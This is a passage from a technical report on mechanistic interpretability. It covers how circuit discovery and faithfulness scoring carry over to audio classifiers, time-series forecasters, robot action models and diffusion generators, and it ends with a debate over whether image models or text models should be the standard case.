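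For other sounds, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates patching on a vision transformer that classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. It patches one MLP block at a time and tracks the logits for "vacuum cleaner" and "rain". This locates influential blocks but doesn't test whether they form a circuit.

Comparison inputs are easier to make for sound than for photographs, because sounds played together add up, whereas an object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. If a researcher mixes the noise of a vacuum cleaner into a recording of rain, the original recording serves as a comparison input that differs only by that noise.

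### Forecasts instead of words

A time series is a list of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, and most time series models predict future values. Some use discrete tokens. According to *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), the first version of the forecaster Chronos rescales the values and rounds them to a fixed set of levels, which it treats as a vocabulary. Later versions use blocks of values instead. Swapping one token in the first version is more complicated than in text, because changing one large value can change the scale and therefore the tokens for all the others.

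Artificial series make better comparison inputs. In a random walk with drift, each value is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + d + εₜ

where d is a constant drift and εₜ is random noise. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) generates series with the same noise and different values of d, and compares the forecasts of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The experiment examines only the outputs, but two such series would be a close counterpart to the sentences about Mary and John. The score could be the difference in slope between the two forecasts.

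The more common score is forecast error, which is a poor measure of faithfulness. Suppose the true value is 10, the model predicts 12 and a circuit predicts 8. Both have a squared error of 4, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly even though their forecasts differ. A test of faithfulness has to compare the circuit's forecasts with the model's, including where the model is wrong.

In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) used forecast error to measure the effects of whole types of component. They studied PatchTST, a transformer whose tokens are blocks of 16 values, on eight datasets. They shuffled 16-step chunks of the input series, then restored one component at a time to the output it had produced on the unshuffled series. Restoring the first MLP block usually recovered more accuracy than restoring the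 first attention layer. They point out that this test favours the MLP block, because its original output already includes what attention contributed.

Kim and Kim then removed attention altogether. Switching it off in the trained model raised the average error by 14.4 per cent, but a PatchTST trained without it from the start was only 2.0 per cent worse. They conclude that the MLP blocks are sufficient. This is true of the design, which can learn to forecast almost as well without attention. But the retrained model isn't evidence that the MLP blocks were a sufficient circuit in the original model, which got much worse when attention was switched off.

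The results of their probes also depend on how many values each token contains. They tested how easily a simple classifier could read properties such as the variance of 16 consecutive values. With 16 values per token, the first MLP block improved the classifier's accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and attention improved it by 6.4. With one value per token, the MLP block improved it by 2.3 points and attention by 10.9. A single value has no variance, so attention first has to bring several values together. A similar change might occur in a circuit, but the probes can't establish that. In the four datasets Kim and Kim checked, the model with one value per token still lost more accuracy without its MLP blocks than without attention.

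Other work on time series extracts features or patches single parts. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos. It found that features in the middle of the encoder mattered most, and that gradually removing features from the encoder's final part improved the forecasts. *TimeSAE* extracts and steers features in the forecaster MOMENT. Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) combined activation patching with sparse autoencoders in a classifier. These experiments can show that a part matters, but they don't test whether a subgraph is sufficient for a forecast or a classification.

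### Movements that a circuit has to reproduce

A robot model takes camera pictures and an instruction, and outputs a movement. A researcher can easily make a comparison input by keeping the same pictures and changing one word of the instruction, for example from "pick up the red block" to "pick up the blue block".

The output is harder to score. Let a₁ be the movement for the original instruction, a₀ the movement for the comparison, and a the movement after patching. One possible score is

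progress = (a − a₀) · (a₁ − a₀) / ‖a₁ − a₀‖²

which is 1 for the original movement and 0 for the comparison. Suppose the red block is at (10, 0), the blue block is at (−10, 0), and the patched model reaches for (0, 8). The progress is 0.5, but the hand misses both blocks. A logit difference halfway between two answers only means that the model is less certain. A movement halfway between two blocks is a third movement, so a researcher also needs to measure how far it strays from the line between them.

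Some robot models divide each direction of movement into small ranges and treat each range as a token. This makes the logit difference usable again, but neighbouring ranges represent nearly the same movement, so choosing the "wrong" one may not matter.

A robot's movements also affect its next input. If a circuit moves the arm slightly differently from the full model, the next camera picture is different too. A circuit might match the model on every recorded picture and still drop the block when it controls the robot. It might also differ from the model on some recorded pictures and still complete the task, because a robot can correct a small mistake once it becomes visible.

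### One network, fifty steps

A diffusion model has a similar loop inside it, because each step starts from the picture that the last one produced:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + s · u(xₖ, k, prompt)

Here xₖ is the noisy picture at step k, u is the change that the network predicts, and s is the size of the step. The weights stay the same throughout, but the input changes from pure noise to an almost finished picture, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit to operate in the early and late steps. In the video generator Wan2.1, for example, the path of a ball was settled by about step 5 of 50, so the heads that determined it may have little effect on the ball in later steps.

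A researcher can give each component a separate node at every step, which makes a 50-step graph 50 times as large. Or they can use one circuit for all the steps, which must contain every edge that any step needs. If different steps need different edges, that circuit could include most of the network even though each step uses only a small part of it.

Sufficiency can also mean two things. One test feeds the circuit the noisy pictures from the full model's run and compares the change it predicts at each step with the full model's prediction. The other lets the circuit generate a picture by itself. Over 50 steps, an early error that grows by 5 per cent at each step becomes more than 11 times as large, while one that shrinks by 5 per cent at each step falls to less than a tenth of its original size. Two circuits that look equally good at a single step could therefore produce very different pictures,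 so a study needs to state which test it used.

### The case for starting from images

Some interpretability researchers think text is the harder case and other kinds of input should be the standard, whereas this report has so far treated text as the standard and every other input as a harder version of it.

One of their arguments is that people ultimately want to understand the physical world, and that studying image generators brings them closer to this than studying language models. A circuit in a language model may explain how the model relates the words "human" and "dog", but this falls short of explaining actual humans and dogs. Someone who studies an image generator has to begin with edges, textures and shapes. By the time they reach a dog, they know a good deal about how the network builds one from patterns in the physical world. On this view, studying text misses the most important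 step, because people have already turned the world into words before the model receives it.

Others reply that this is why text is useful. People reason about things like chairs and dogs, and text is already at that level, whereas a photograph is a grid of coloured dots that depends on the camera angle and the light. Those who favour text also expect the general rules of how networks learn and store information to be much the same for any rich kind of data. If so, it makes sense to study those rules where experiments are easiest. This argument works for questions about networks in general, but not for questions about how a model's internal states relate to the physical world.

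A second, practical argument is that image models can be much smaller than language models that are equally impressive in their own field, and that their ideal output is sometimes known exactly. An image autoencoder should return the picture it was given, and a model of a computer-generated scene can be checked against the scene, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of a sentence. Small size helps any search for a circuit. Knowing the ideal output helps less, because a circuit has to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. Computer-generated scenes are more useful as a source of closely matched comparison inputs.

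The third argument is that working with language makes researchers overconfident. They pick a concept that already has a name, such as the indirect object, and search for its circuit. But a model may also rely on many patterns that nobody has named, and this method misses them. Fewer of the patterns in image generators have ready-made names, so researchers would have to learn how to describe unfamiliar ones, and could then apply those methods to text.

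The protein study gives both sides some support. Researchers first described induction heads in language models, and knowing about them helped Pomerants and colleagues recognise a similar mechanism in a model trained on very different data. But they labelled the neurons from a list of existing biological concepts, so a useful pattern without a name would have received the nearest label or none.
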